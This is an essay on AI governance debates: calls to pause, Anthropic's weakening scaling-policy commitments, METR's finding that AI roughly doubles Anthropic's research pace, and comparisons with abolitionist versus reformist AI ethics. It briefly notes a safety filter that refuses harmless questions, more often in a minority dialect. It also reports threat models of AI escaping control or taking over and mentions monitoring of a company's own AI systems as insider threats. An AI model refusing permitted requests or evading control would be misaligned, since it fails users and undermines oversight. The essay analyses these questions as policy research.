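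A reader objected to the tenfold figure, putting the chance of catastrophe at about 60% and estimating that even a strong international treaty would lower it only to about 50%. If controlling advanced AI is extremely hard, a stop of a few years will not help much. Christiano answered that in that case a good policy would require a much longer stop. His optimism rested on a guess that clear signs of danger would come before a catastrophe. People who expect the first serious failure to be catastrophic have no reason to share that optimism.

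Holden Karnofsky, who had long led the foundation Open Philanthropy, went further. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that, if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, under regulation, and the pause would cover better algorithms and new chips as well as bigger training runs. He thought it might have to last for decades, with short advances in between. He put the risk of a world run by AI systems with the wrong goals above 10% if companies built advanced AI soon. But because most people did not share his estimate, he backed scaling policies, which people who thought the danger remote could also accept. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to treat his conclusion with caution, though the rest of the essay is unlikely to please an AI company's investors.

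Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour thought this sort of compromise was dishonest. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they wrote that many safety researchers privately believed all progress towards general AI should stop, but publicly promoted scaling policies because these seemed more feasible. Politicians then told the two men that theirs was a minority view and that the experts had found an acceptable way to continue. Leahy and Alfour complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the policy to make a moratorium look like the extreme end of an extreme position. They directed this charge of co-optation more at other people in AI safety than at the companies.

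Leahy and Alfour singled out Christiano's silence as the most conspicuous. His post appeared the same day and Karnofsky's within the week, so two of the most prominent supporters of scaling policies did say publicly that a broad enough pause would be safer. That weakens the accusation of lying. A reader of Leahy and Alfour's post also objected that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. The comparison works if the campaigner mentions the $20 when asked. Their practical point still stands, because legislators who read a company's policy do not usually read its supporters' forum posts.

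### Yudkowsky's shutdown and the risk of backfiring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worried about superintelligence for two decades, called for much more drastic measures months before the first scaling policy appeared. In *Time* on 29 March 2023, he wrote that he had not signed the pause letter because it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. In his view, the AI would kill people without needing to hate them, because it would not care about them and could use the matter they are made of.

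He argued that engineers usually learn by building something, watching it fail and trying again, but that nobody could try again after losing control of a superintelligence. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track the sale of chips, and lower the legal limit on computing power as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. Leahy and Alfour counted his article among the few clear public calls to stop.

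Some critics of Yudkowsky dispute that catastrophe is nearly certain. Others accept much of the danger but worry that a partial pause would make it worse. Christiano thought that if only Western countries halted large training runs while factories kept making chips, some work would move to countries with looser rules, and developers could catch up faster after the pause. Karnofsky feared that careful people would obey a pause while careless people evaded it. He also feared that campaigners would seem to have raised a false alarm if a pause ended without disaster.

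Suppose the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold in effective compute every year, but a law freezes them for two years while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the law lapses, a developer could in principle make a sixteenfold jump at once, instead of two fourfold steps with a test after each. That jump would exceed the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of such catching up by lifting the limit in stages, or by restricting chips as well.

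Karnofsky thought a partial pause in the form of a US law against training runs above the current size would probably do good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously the US took the risk. He opposed a pause imposed through executive orders that the next president would probably overturn.

Yudkowsky's plan avoids most of these problems because it covers hardware and every country. But it requires governments to be willing to use force, and few would threaten a rival's data centres over a danger they do not yet believe in. One reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that a hardware pause of ten years or more would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. Another suggested that, without a treaty, the public could come to see building general AI as shameful, and the industry would lose its funders and recruits.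 No government has halted large training runs, so there has been no real test of whether a pause would backfire or whether a taboo would work.

### What happened to the stopping clause

Anthropic has revised its scaling policy many times since 2023. The table compares what each version committed the company to do when its safeguards fell behind.

| Version | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|
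| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards are not ready for the next level |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Do not train or release a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. Temporary measures may stand in, and Anthropic may lower the requirements if a rival crosses the threshold without equivalent protection |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No commitment to stop. Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk |
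| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a note that Anthropic remains free to pause if it thinks fit |
| Version of July 2026 | Company plans, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |

The commitment was still firmly worded as late as May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing a promise "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly describes the old approach as safeguards that "would be required to keep risk at an acceptable level", backed by a commitment to pause.

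Anthropic's commitment to pause came under pressure as its models got better at AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling out that it had was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy. PC Gamer reported that the new version dropped the commitment to pause.

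Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more open and accountable. One of the people who led the rewrite argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to stop even if others did not. Critics answered that employees had not described the promise that way in 2023, and that the company could have written such a condition plainly into the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, welcomed the candour but concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had given up hard commitments and would now rely on "reasonable-to-us arguments" that benefits exceeded risks.

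This weakened Hubinger's argument. A conditional pause works only while its conditions remain in place, and Anthropic removed them as its models neared a threshold that it could no longer confidently rule out. Aguirre had predicted that competition would work against a promise made by one company alone. Version 3.2 of the new policy did add some outside scrutiny by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in how the company runs, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

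Other leading developers had left themselves similar ways to avoid a pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 ruled out further development of any model that it still rated a "critical" risk after adding safeguards. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it would pause work, or add measures such as more precise tests, if a model neared a critical level before suitable safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on what other companies did.

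### METR's estimate of faster progress

Because version 3.0 relies on reports, its value depends largely on their quality. METR, which helped invent scaling policies under its old name, examined several of these reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

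The August report mattered more, because it covered how close Anthropic was to a new threshold. Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI doubles the speed at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two seemed plausible.

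In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a factor of two. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators, the best evidence available, implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

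On the same day, 5 November 2026, METR published a broader assessment, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

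The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

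The exact figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. But METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck to its growth over the next year.

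In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of what they found most informative. The company said this material could help other developers to speed up. That is a sensible precaution if one fears a race, but it means the public can't check the strongest evidence and must rely on METR's word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credited Anthropic with allowing the investigation but wanted Congress to subpoena the company for the rest.

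Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, making two in all.
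2. For the total to double to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. They must improve three times as fast.
3. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace without more experiments takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra estimates the extra labour at about four to nine times. She thinks it may now be ten, since easy discoveries run out and each further one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally put the gain at around twelve times. If the true acceleration is only 1.4, the same calculation gives a little over three times, since better methods would have to contribute 1.8 units and 1.8 × 1.8 is about 3.2. The estimate of extra labour inside the company therefore depends heavily on METR's uncertain figure.

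In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold meant doubling AI progress, not doubling its researchers' productivity. Under that definition, its staff could become several times as productive before the company reached the threshold, so a threshold based on productivity would have given an earlier warning.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

Cotra wrote on 6 November that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic agreed four days later in a document for investors, which had to describe the risks because the company was about to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive drafts. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet"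 the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

In a technical report published a day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy has two tests. One is for a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, and the other is for a doubled pace across models, which Anthropic may either observe or expect. Zinner thinks it sensible to let the company act on a forecast, because test scores lag behind the research that produces them. But the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them and when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

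Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its research. Under the policy, Anthropic would then record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It would also do ambitious security research, test its models systematically for dangerous goals, and describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders may review. The policy also contains tougher recommendations for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes the company as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

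Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required more than the policy in force in November 2026. It set a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI development and required safeguards beyond level 3 once that threshold was reached. If Anthropic had reached it without those safeguards, it would have had to hold back training until they were ready, find temporary measures, or invoke the exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic might have had the safeguards ready, but the later policy did not make training depend on that.

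Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone would hand the lead to rivals who take fewer precautions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but refusing to slow down unless the whole industry does, although Amodei had called for a general slowdown in September. Reformers can point to the eleven weeks that independent evaluators spent inside a leading developer, which no pause campaign has achieved, and to the evaluators' public statement that the company had understated its own acceleration. But the evaluators could not make the company slow down.

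That month, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until security and the control of AI were in much better shape. His position had changed less than this suggests. He had written in 2023 that if protective measures did not improve, the question would be when to pause, not whether, and he had supported scaling policies partly because he expected them to force those improvements.

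## How the two splits compare

Abolitionists in both fields argue that reform makes a harmful system respectable. Reformers in both reply that refusing to compromise wins nothing and gives up influence. But the two groups of abolitionists want to stop different things for different reasons, which limits what they could ask for together.

### The charge of co-optation

In AI ethics, Stark, Greene and Hoffmann make the broadest version of the charge in *Critical Perspectives on Governance Mechanisms for AI/ML Systems* (2020). They argue that bias-reducing software, statements of principle, national strategies, industry standards and appeals to human rights have each, in practice, strengthened the companies and governments that build AI. Industry standards, for example, help firms coordinate, which tends to support the industry's growth.

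The AI Now Institute explains why companies might welcome audits and impact assessments. These require a company to follow a procedure but seldom forbid it to do anything, so a large company can treat them as a routine expense. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes a typical case, in which a hired firm tests an algorithm against some fairness measures and documents the gaps. The report goes into a file and the algorithm keeps running. Nobody has to ask whether the system would be just if it worked perfectly.

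In AI safety, Leahy and Alfour made the same charge when they complained of "safety-washing". *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) provides some evidence about what happened to the commitments they distrusted. Zhu traced 710 commitments through every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts clearly identified only 36% of the material changes. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

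A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually checked about a third of it, so the exact shares could shift. A developer may also have good reasons to weaken a commitment, such as a safeguard that turned out not to work, but that doesn't explain why weakenings were harder to find in the announcements. Anthropic does better than most at disclosing changes, since it has published a marked-up text of every revision since version 2.2.

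Evidence of this kind is scarcer in AI ethics. *Auditing of AI* (2024) reports Sloane's argument that current audits are toothless and may legitimise harmful systems. It adds that researchers had yet to test such claims, or claims in favour of audits. Individual cases support both sides, and in Los Angeles an audit helped to end Operation LASER.

### What reformers say abolition costs

Reformers start from what governments will accept. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that he led, arguing that legislators find it much easier to require what AI companies already do. The record partly supports him. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky concedes that no government has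 come close to requiring a pause under set conditions. Hubinger, who once hoped scaling policies would lead to such a law, commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should now put less weight on that plan.

Karnofsky thinks the same record is even worse for people who wanted an immediate pause. A critic in the discussion replied that most of the field had never tried to win one, and guessed that about 60% of its talent and money had moved into testing models and developing company commitments. Others thought that estimate was too high. Karnofsky's comparison would be stronger if both strategies had received similar resources.

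Influence inside companies can also backfire. Landau-Taylor (2025) reports in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Karnofsky got a seat on its board. He concludes that the people who most feared AI have done more than anyone to speed up its development. He can't show how fast the race would have gone without them, but the board seat didn't slow OpenAI down. He also criticizes pause campaigners. If they convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, he expects the government to develop it for the military.

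### What abolitionists want to stop, and why

Abolitionists in AI ethics mostly want to end a use of AI, such as scanning crowds for the police, while those in AI safety want to prevent companies from developing something new. A city that bans police facial recognition protects its residents from its own police even if other cities allow it. A country that stops training larger models gains much less by acting alone, because a system that escapes control anywhere could harm people everywhere. The objection that rivals will carry on is therefore much stronger against a pause in training than against a city ban.

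Some abolitionists in AI ethics object to the technique itself. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, the Brazilian computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026) follows a face through a modern recognition system. The software finds the face in a camera frame of about 2 million pixel values, marks five landmark points on it, and uses them to produce a standardised image of 12,544 pixels. It turns that image into a list of 512 numbers, then compares the list with another to produce a single similarity score. Da Hora objects that institutions trust this score over other ways of knowing a person and that the person cannot contest the terms of the conversion, neither of which greater accuracy would change.

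A reformer could offer people a legal right to challenge a match before a human judge. That would meet part of the complaint, but da Hora wants institutions to stop using such numbers altogether to decide people's rights and access.

No test result would persuade her to accept facial recognition, but many supporters of a pause would accept advanced AI if someone showed how to control it. Landau-Taylor doubts that waiting would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling new technology, so a delay of five or ten years could leave the decision to less capable ones. This is a good objection to a pause with a fixed end date. It is weaker against a pause that ends only when someone shows that training is safe, although a worse government might also be worse at judging whether it is.

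The two groups also have different fears, since critics of police AI worry about systems that do exactly what the police want and people in AI safety worry about systems that do things nobody wants. Better methods for keeping AI obedient would reassure a pause campaigner, but they would not address the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's concerns and could make surveillance more effective.

Reformers in the two fields differ in how close they are to the companies they check. The AI Now Institute distinguishes between in-house audits, audits by paid contractors, and audits by people with no contract with the company. *Gender Shades* was an independent audit, but evaluators in AI safety need a company's cooperation to test a model it has not released, because outsiders cannot buy it. Karnofsky raises another difficulty, which is that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community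 and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company.

This contrast has exceptions. Consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC sell algorithmic audits, so AI ethics has its own paid auditors. It also has insiders who refused to cooperate, such as the Google employees whose 2018 protests against work on military AI led to Tech Won't Build It, a campaign that Stark and colleagues praise. These workers claimed a say because the company needed their labour, and some stopped work. The Anthropic staff who wrote scaling policies set conditions on the company's work but kept doing it.

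The fields also disagree about how capable AI is. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) argues for refusing, instead of reforming, "Impossible AI", meaning systems that cannot do what their makers claim. It draws on work by Raji and others on the "fallacy of AI functionality", the assumption that a system basically works and only needs to become fairer. Pause campaigners start from the belief that AI will soon work extremely well. Both can be right, because they are usually talking about different software. Software sold to detect criminality in a face does not work, while frontier models do. But if the two groups lobbied a legislator together, they would have to explain whether they object to AI because it doesn't work or because it works too well.

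### Four questions for four measures

Critical Resistance asks whether a police reform cuts funding, challenges the idea that police make people safer, takes away tools and reduces scale. For AI companies, funding means revenue and investment, tools means data, computing power and models, and scale means how much AI the companies build and how widely it is used. The question about safety needs the most change. It becomes whether a reform challenges the claim that people are safer if these companies keep building, as long as they build carefully.

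| | Accuracy audit of face software | City ban on police facial recognition | Responsible scaling policy | Conditional pause on larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cut the companies' money? | No, unless customers cancel | Slightly | No | Disputed: investment might fall, but sales of existing models would continue |
| Does it challenge the claim that careful building keeps people safe? | No | Yes, for police use | Disputed: it admits the danger but implies that the company can manage it | Yes, until someone meets the conditions |
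| Does it take away tools? | No, and the company may collect more faces | Yes from the police, no from the vendor | Only if the company has to stop | It blocks new models but leaves existing ones |
| Does it reduce scale? | No | Yes, in that city | Only if the company has to stop | It limits growth but shrinks nothing |

Accuracy audits fail for much the same reasons as body cameras. Critical Resistance also objects that some boards that oversee the police become "structurally invested in their existence". Firms that sell audits have a similar interest, because they need systems to audit.

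The four questions leave out whether a change helps anyone soon. Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals?*, include this among five tests of a radical reform:

1. It shrinks the system that does the harm.
2. It relies on forms of organisation that contradict existing arrangements.
3. It moves power to the people directly affected.
4. It acknowledges and repairs past harm.
5. It improves those people's material conditions, or at least doesn't worsen them.

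An audit that leads a vendor to cut false alerts by 90% does well on the fifth test, because police then stop fewer innocent people. However, *Abolition by Algorithm* warns that traditional fairness measures can rate a policy as unfair even when it massively reduces the number of people mistreated because of their race.

The city ban does best on the four questions, but mainly as a limit on police. The vendor can still sell to shops, landlords and other cities. Stark and colleagues call local bans a welcome first step, but note that they generally leave out private companies and often miss related tools, such as software that analyses how people walk.

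A scaling policy with a binding stop is the hardest measure to classify. Its supporters can argue that it would limit both tools and scale once a model crossed a threshold. It also sets in advance what consequence should follow each test result, which few bias audits do. The AI Now Institute complains that auditors often lack an agreed standard of harm, and contrasts them with regulators who investigate whether a company has broken a clear rule. In this respect, a well-written scaling policy is stricter than most of what reformers in AI ethics have won.

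Opponents can answer that the policy shrinks nothing before the threshold is reached, and meanwhile gives legislators a reason to leave the company alone. They can also say that the promise to stop never bound anyone. Williams and Freund, who already thought an actual pause unlikely, point out that even Anthropic's first policy had an escape clause, though only for an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened it. Karnofsky himself doesn't believe that such a policy would make any leading company pause for long on its own. Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted, that he had never had the "tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy, though a reader asked where he had said so beforehand.

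Karnofsky's account suggests that the threat of a stop can also distort the tests meant to trigger it. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the abilities that would force a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but a harsher penalty gives any company that judges its own tests a stronger reason to pass its models.

A stop is binding only if someone other than the company judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, and if the company cannot rewrite the rule when a model reaches it. A law could meet both conditions. A scaling policy that met them would take power from the companies as soon as it came into force, so it could count as a non-reformist reform in Gorz's sense. It is doubtful that the policy would meet the prison abolitionists' narrower definition before the stop takes effect, because nothing shrinks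 until then. A voluntary policy that the company can revise meets neither definition.

Like the Californian prison moratorium that Gilmore campaigned for, a conditional pause would stop new building and leave what already exists. Companies would keep their models and the income from them. A limit on the size of training runs might protect that income for a while, since nobody could release a much larger model, although smaller rivals could catch up to the limit.

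The pause does worse on the five tests. It would mainly give power to governments and technical experts, and would not repair past harms such as Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest. An abolitionist in AI ethics could therefore support a pause and still deny that it is an abolitionist measure.

### Whether accusations drive allies away

Lee thinks that calling reformers agents of oppression loses abolitionists allies and discourages progressive reformers from shaping decisions about AI in criminal justice. *Reforming Abolition* cites American politicians who call themselves abolitionists but want fairly modest changes. Activists who dismiss them as co-opters may lose a way into political debates that used to exclude the movement. The law professor Rachel Barkow goes further, according to Defector's *Prison Abolition Is Pragmatic*, which tries to rebut her. She argues that campaigns to defund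 the police provoke a backlash, and that abolitionists who oppose some incremental reforms sacrifice people who need help now to a utopia that will never arrive.

The response to Leahy and Alfour's 2023 post gives Lee some support. They accused colleagues of lying, and one participant said the comment with by far the most votes was about the word "lying", not about whether companies should stop. Another reader worried that people who honestly disagreed would face the same accusation.

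In *Reformism Isn't Liberation, It's Counterinsurgency* (2020), Dylan Rodríguez makes the abolitionist reply that to reform a system is to adjust isolated parts of it "in order to protect that system from total collapse". If he is right, reformers' work helps the system survive, so abolitionists have no reason to treat them as slower allies and avoid offending them. Abolitionists can also give Barkow the practical answer that they already support partial changes, such as capping police overtime, and reject only those that give police more money, tools or legitimacy.

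Abolitionists can also cite cases where their criticism proved right. In the 2026 discussion of Anthropic's policy, one participant admitted that a long-standing critic's view of scaling policies had held up better than their own. Criticism also does not always drive people away. Raji and Buolamwini came to support bans on some uses of face software after abolitionists had attacked the effort to make it more accurate. Nobody seems to have measured how often such criticism persuades reformers and how often it repels them, so Lee's warning is plausible but untested.

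Abolitionists could criticize how institutions co-opt reform work without accusing the reformers of complicity. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Elettra Bietti looks for a middle ground between "ethics-washing" and "ethics-bashing", which dismisses ethics work too broadly. An institution can co-opt work without its author's help, as when a police department cites an honest audit to defend a bad program. Campaigners can attack that use of the audit without treating the auditor as an enemy.

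### Which pairs could share a demand

The table takes up the suggestion in *Reforming Abolition* to look at people's grounds first, and applies it to all six pairs of positions.

| Pair | A demand they could share | Would they share the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists and reformers in AI ethics | A ban on police facial recognition | Partly. Both object to discrimination, but abolitionists would keep the ban even if the software became accurate and the police followed strict rules |
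| Abolitionists and reformers in AI safety | A legal pause that covers every developer | Mostly. Both fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about what to do until such a law exists |
| Abolitionists in both fields | An end to training more capable general-purpose models | No. AI ethics abolitionists object to the companies' power and to systems without a defined purpose. AI safety abolitionists think nobody could control the result |
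| Reformers in both fields | Outside tests that companies cannot refuse | No. AI ethics reformers look for unequal errors, and AI safety reformers look for dangerous abilities |
| AI ethics reformers and AI safety abolitionists | Proof of safety before a company may train or sell a system | No. AI ethics reformers want products that work for everyone, and AI safety abolitionists want to avoid a catastrophe |
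| AI ethics abolitionists and AI safety reformers | Little beyond openness about what companies are doing | No. AI safety reformers want careful companies to keep training, and AI ethics abolitionists don't want a better-run version of the same industry |

The demand for proof in advance has the widest appeal. Learned-Miller and colleagues modeled their regulator of face software on the Food and Drug Administration, and Aguirre wanted AI developers to satisfy outside bodies before each new step. Karnofsky says that if a government asked him how to keep the risks low, he too would recommend rules inspired by that agency. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, wants a system of regulation that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission", as the institute's *Related Press* page recorded in September 2026.

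AI ethics abolitionists could support this rule for general-purpose models, because Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can specify safety tests for a system with no defined purpose. But these abolitionists could not support it for police facial recognition, because a licence would make the technology more acceptable.

Abolitionists in both fields could campaign together against larger models as long as nobody knows how to control them. Landau-Taylor reports that some people in AI safety describe other opponents of AI as Luddites, while others favour alliances of convenience with them. Such an alliance would be harder to maintain if researchers solved the control problem, because many supporters of a pause would then want training to resume, while their partners in AI ethics would still object to the companies that owned the models and the institutions that used them.

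## 2020–2026: cooperation between reformers in the two fields

Two large studies of research papers found that scholars seldom cross the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety. One would expect reformers to cross it more easily than abolitionists, because two people can support the same test or disclosure rule without agreeing on which harm matters most. Since 2024, though, campaigns for AI safety laws have brought together a wider range of people, including actors, ironworkers and privacy advocates. Few of them came from the groups that made algorithmic bias a public issue.

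### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, AI ethics and AI security, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list. These two groups were almost the same size, and only 9.5% of papers had keywords from both lists.

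Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. They linked every pair who had written together, and 83.1% of the links joined two authors from the same field. The share was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors.

These figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. If the same people had chosen their partners at random, about 51 of the 100 links would still have stayed inside one field, because the fields are similar in size. The actual number was about 83, so researchers clearly do keep to their own field, but only by about 32 links more than chance would produce.

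The calculation also allows for only two kinds of author, although 51% of these repeat authors had worked on both subjects by the keyword measure. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left them out or to have assigned each one to a side. These authors are the most likely to bridge the fields, so the result probably overstates the separation.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so the network would depend on a few prolific people wherever one drew the boundary. The distance between the fields shows more clearly in the share of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other, which was only 16.9%,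 compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked whether papers in one field deal with the other field's ideas. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had left out. The papers run to July 2025. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The papers were then sorted into four groups by whether each score was high (3 or 4) or low. The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

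| Group | Engages with the other field's positions | Combines the two fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |

The 95.4% disengagement rate does not necessarily indicate hostility. A paper on error rates in face recognition, for example, has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. Papers that mention the other field only in passing also count as disengaged, and these make up 34% of all safety papers and 21% of all ethics papers. Among the papers that did engage, ethics papers accounted for 26 of the 32 confrontational ones, and safety papers for 38 of the 59 bridge-building ones.

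Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on 272 papers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons in disputed cases and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures overstate the model's accuracy. They also checked only 100 papers that the model had called disengaged. Each percentage point of error among all the papers it called disengaged would mean about 34 misplaced papers, more than half the number of bridging papers.

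Both studies sort papers by subject and do not record whether their authors want to reform a technology or abolish it. Co-authorship is also a poor guide to researchers' politics, because researchers mostly write with people in their own laboratory or department, and two people who have never written a paper together can testify for the same bill. Neither study would include a union of actors or ironworkers.

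### Tests that both fields use

Reformers in the two fields can help each other most with testing. A bias audit and a test for dangerous capabilities follow similar steps. The tester picks a harm, builds questions or images that should reveal it, runs them on the system and compares the results with a standard. *Gender Shades* compared results across groups of people in photographs, whereas a test for biological-weapons capabilities compares volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't.

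Researchers in both fields also question their own tests of AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters in each field discuss what such a test can establish. Among the ethics papers, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Among the safety papers, Levinstein and Herrmann examine probes, which are meant to detect from a model's inner workings whether it treats a sentence as true. They warn that a probe may instead detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation.

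Safeguards from the two fields can also work against each other. Weidinger and colleagues, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, report that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups. Suppose a filter stops 95% of requests for help with weapons, but also refuses 1% of harmless questions in standard English and 6% in a minority dialect. A safety evaluator might approve it even though a bias auditor would reject it. Roytburg and Miller propose joint benchmarks that a model would pass only if it both resisted misuse and treated groups equally. There is little sign of such work yet. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with resistance to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

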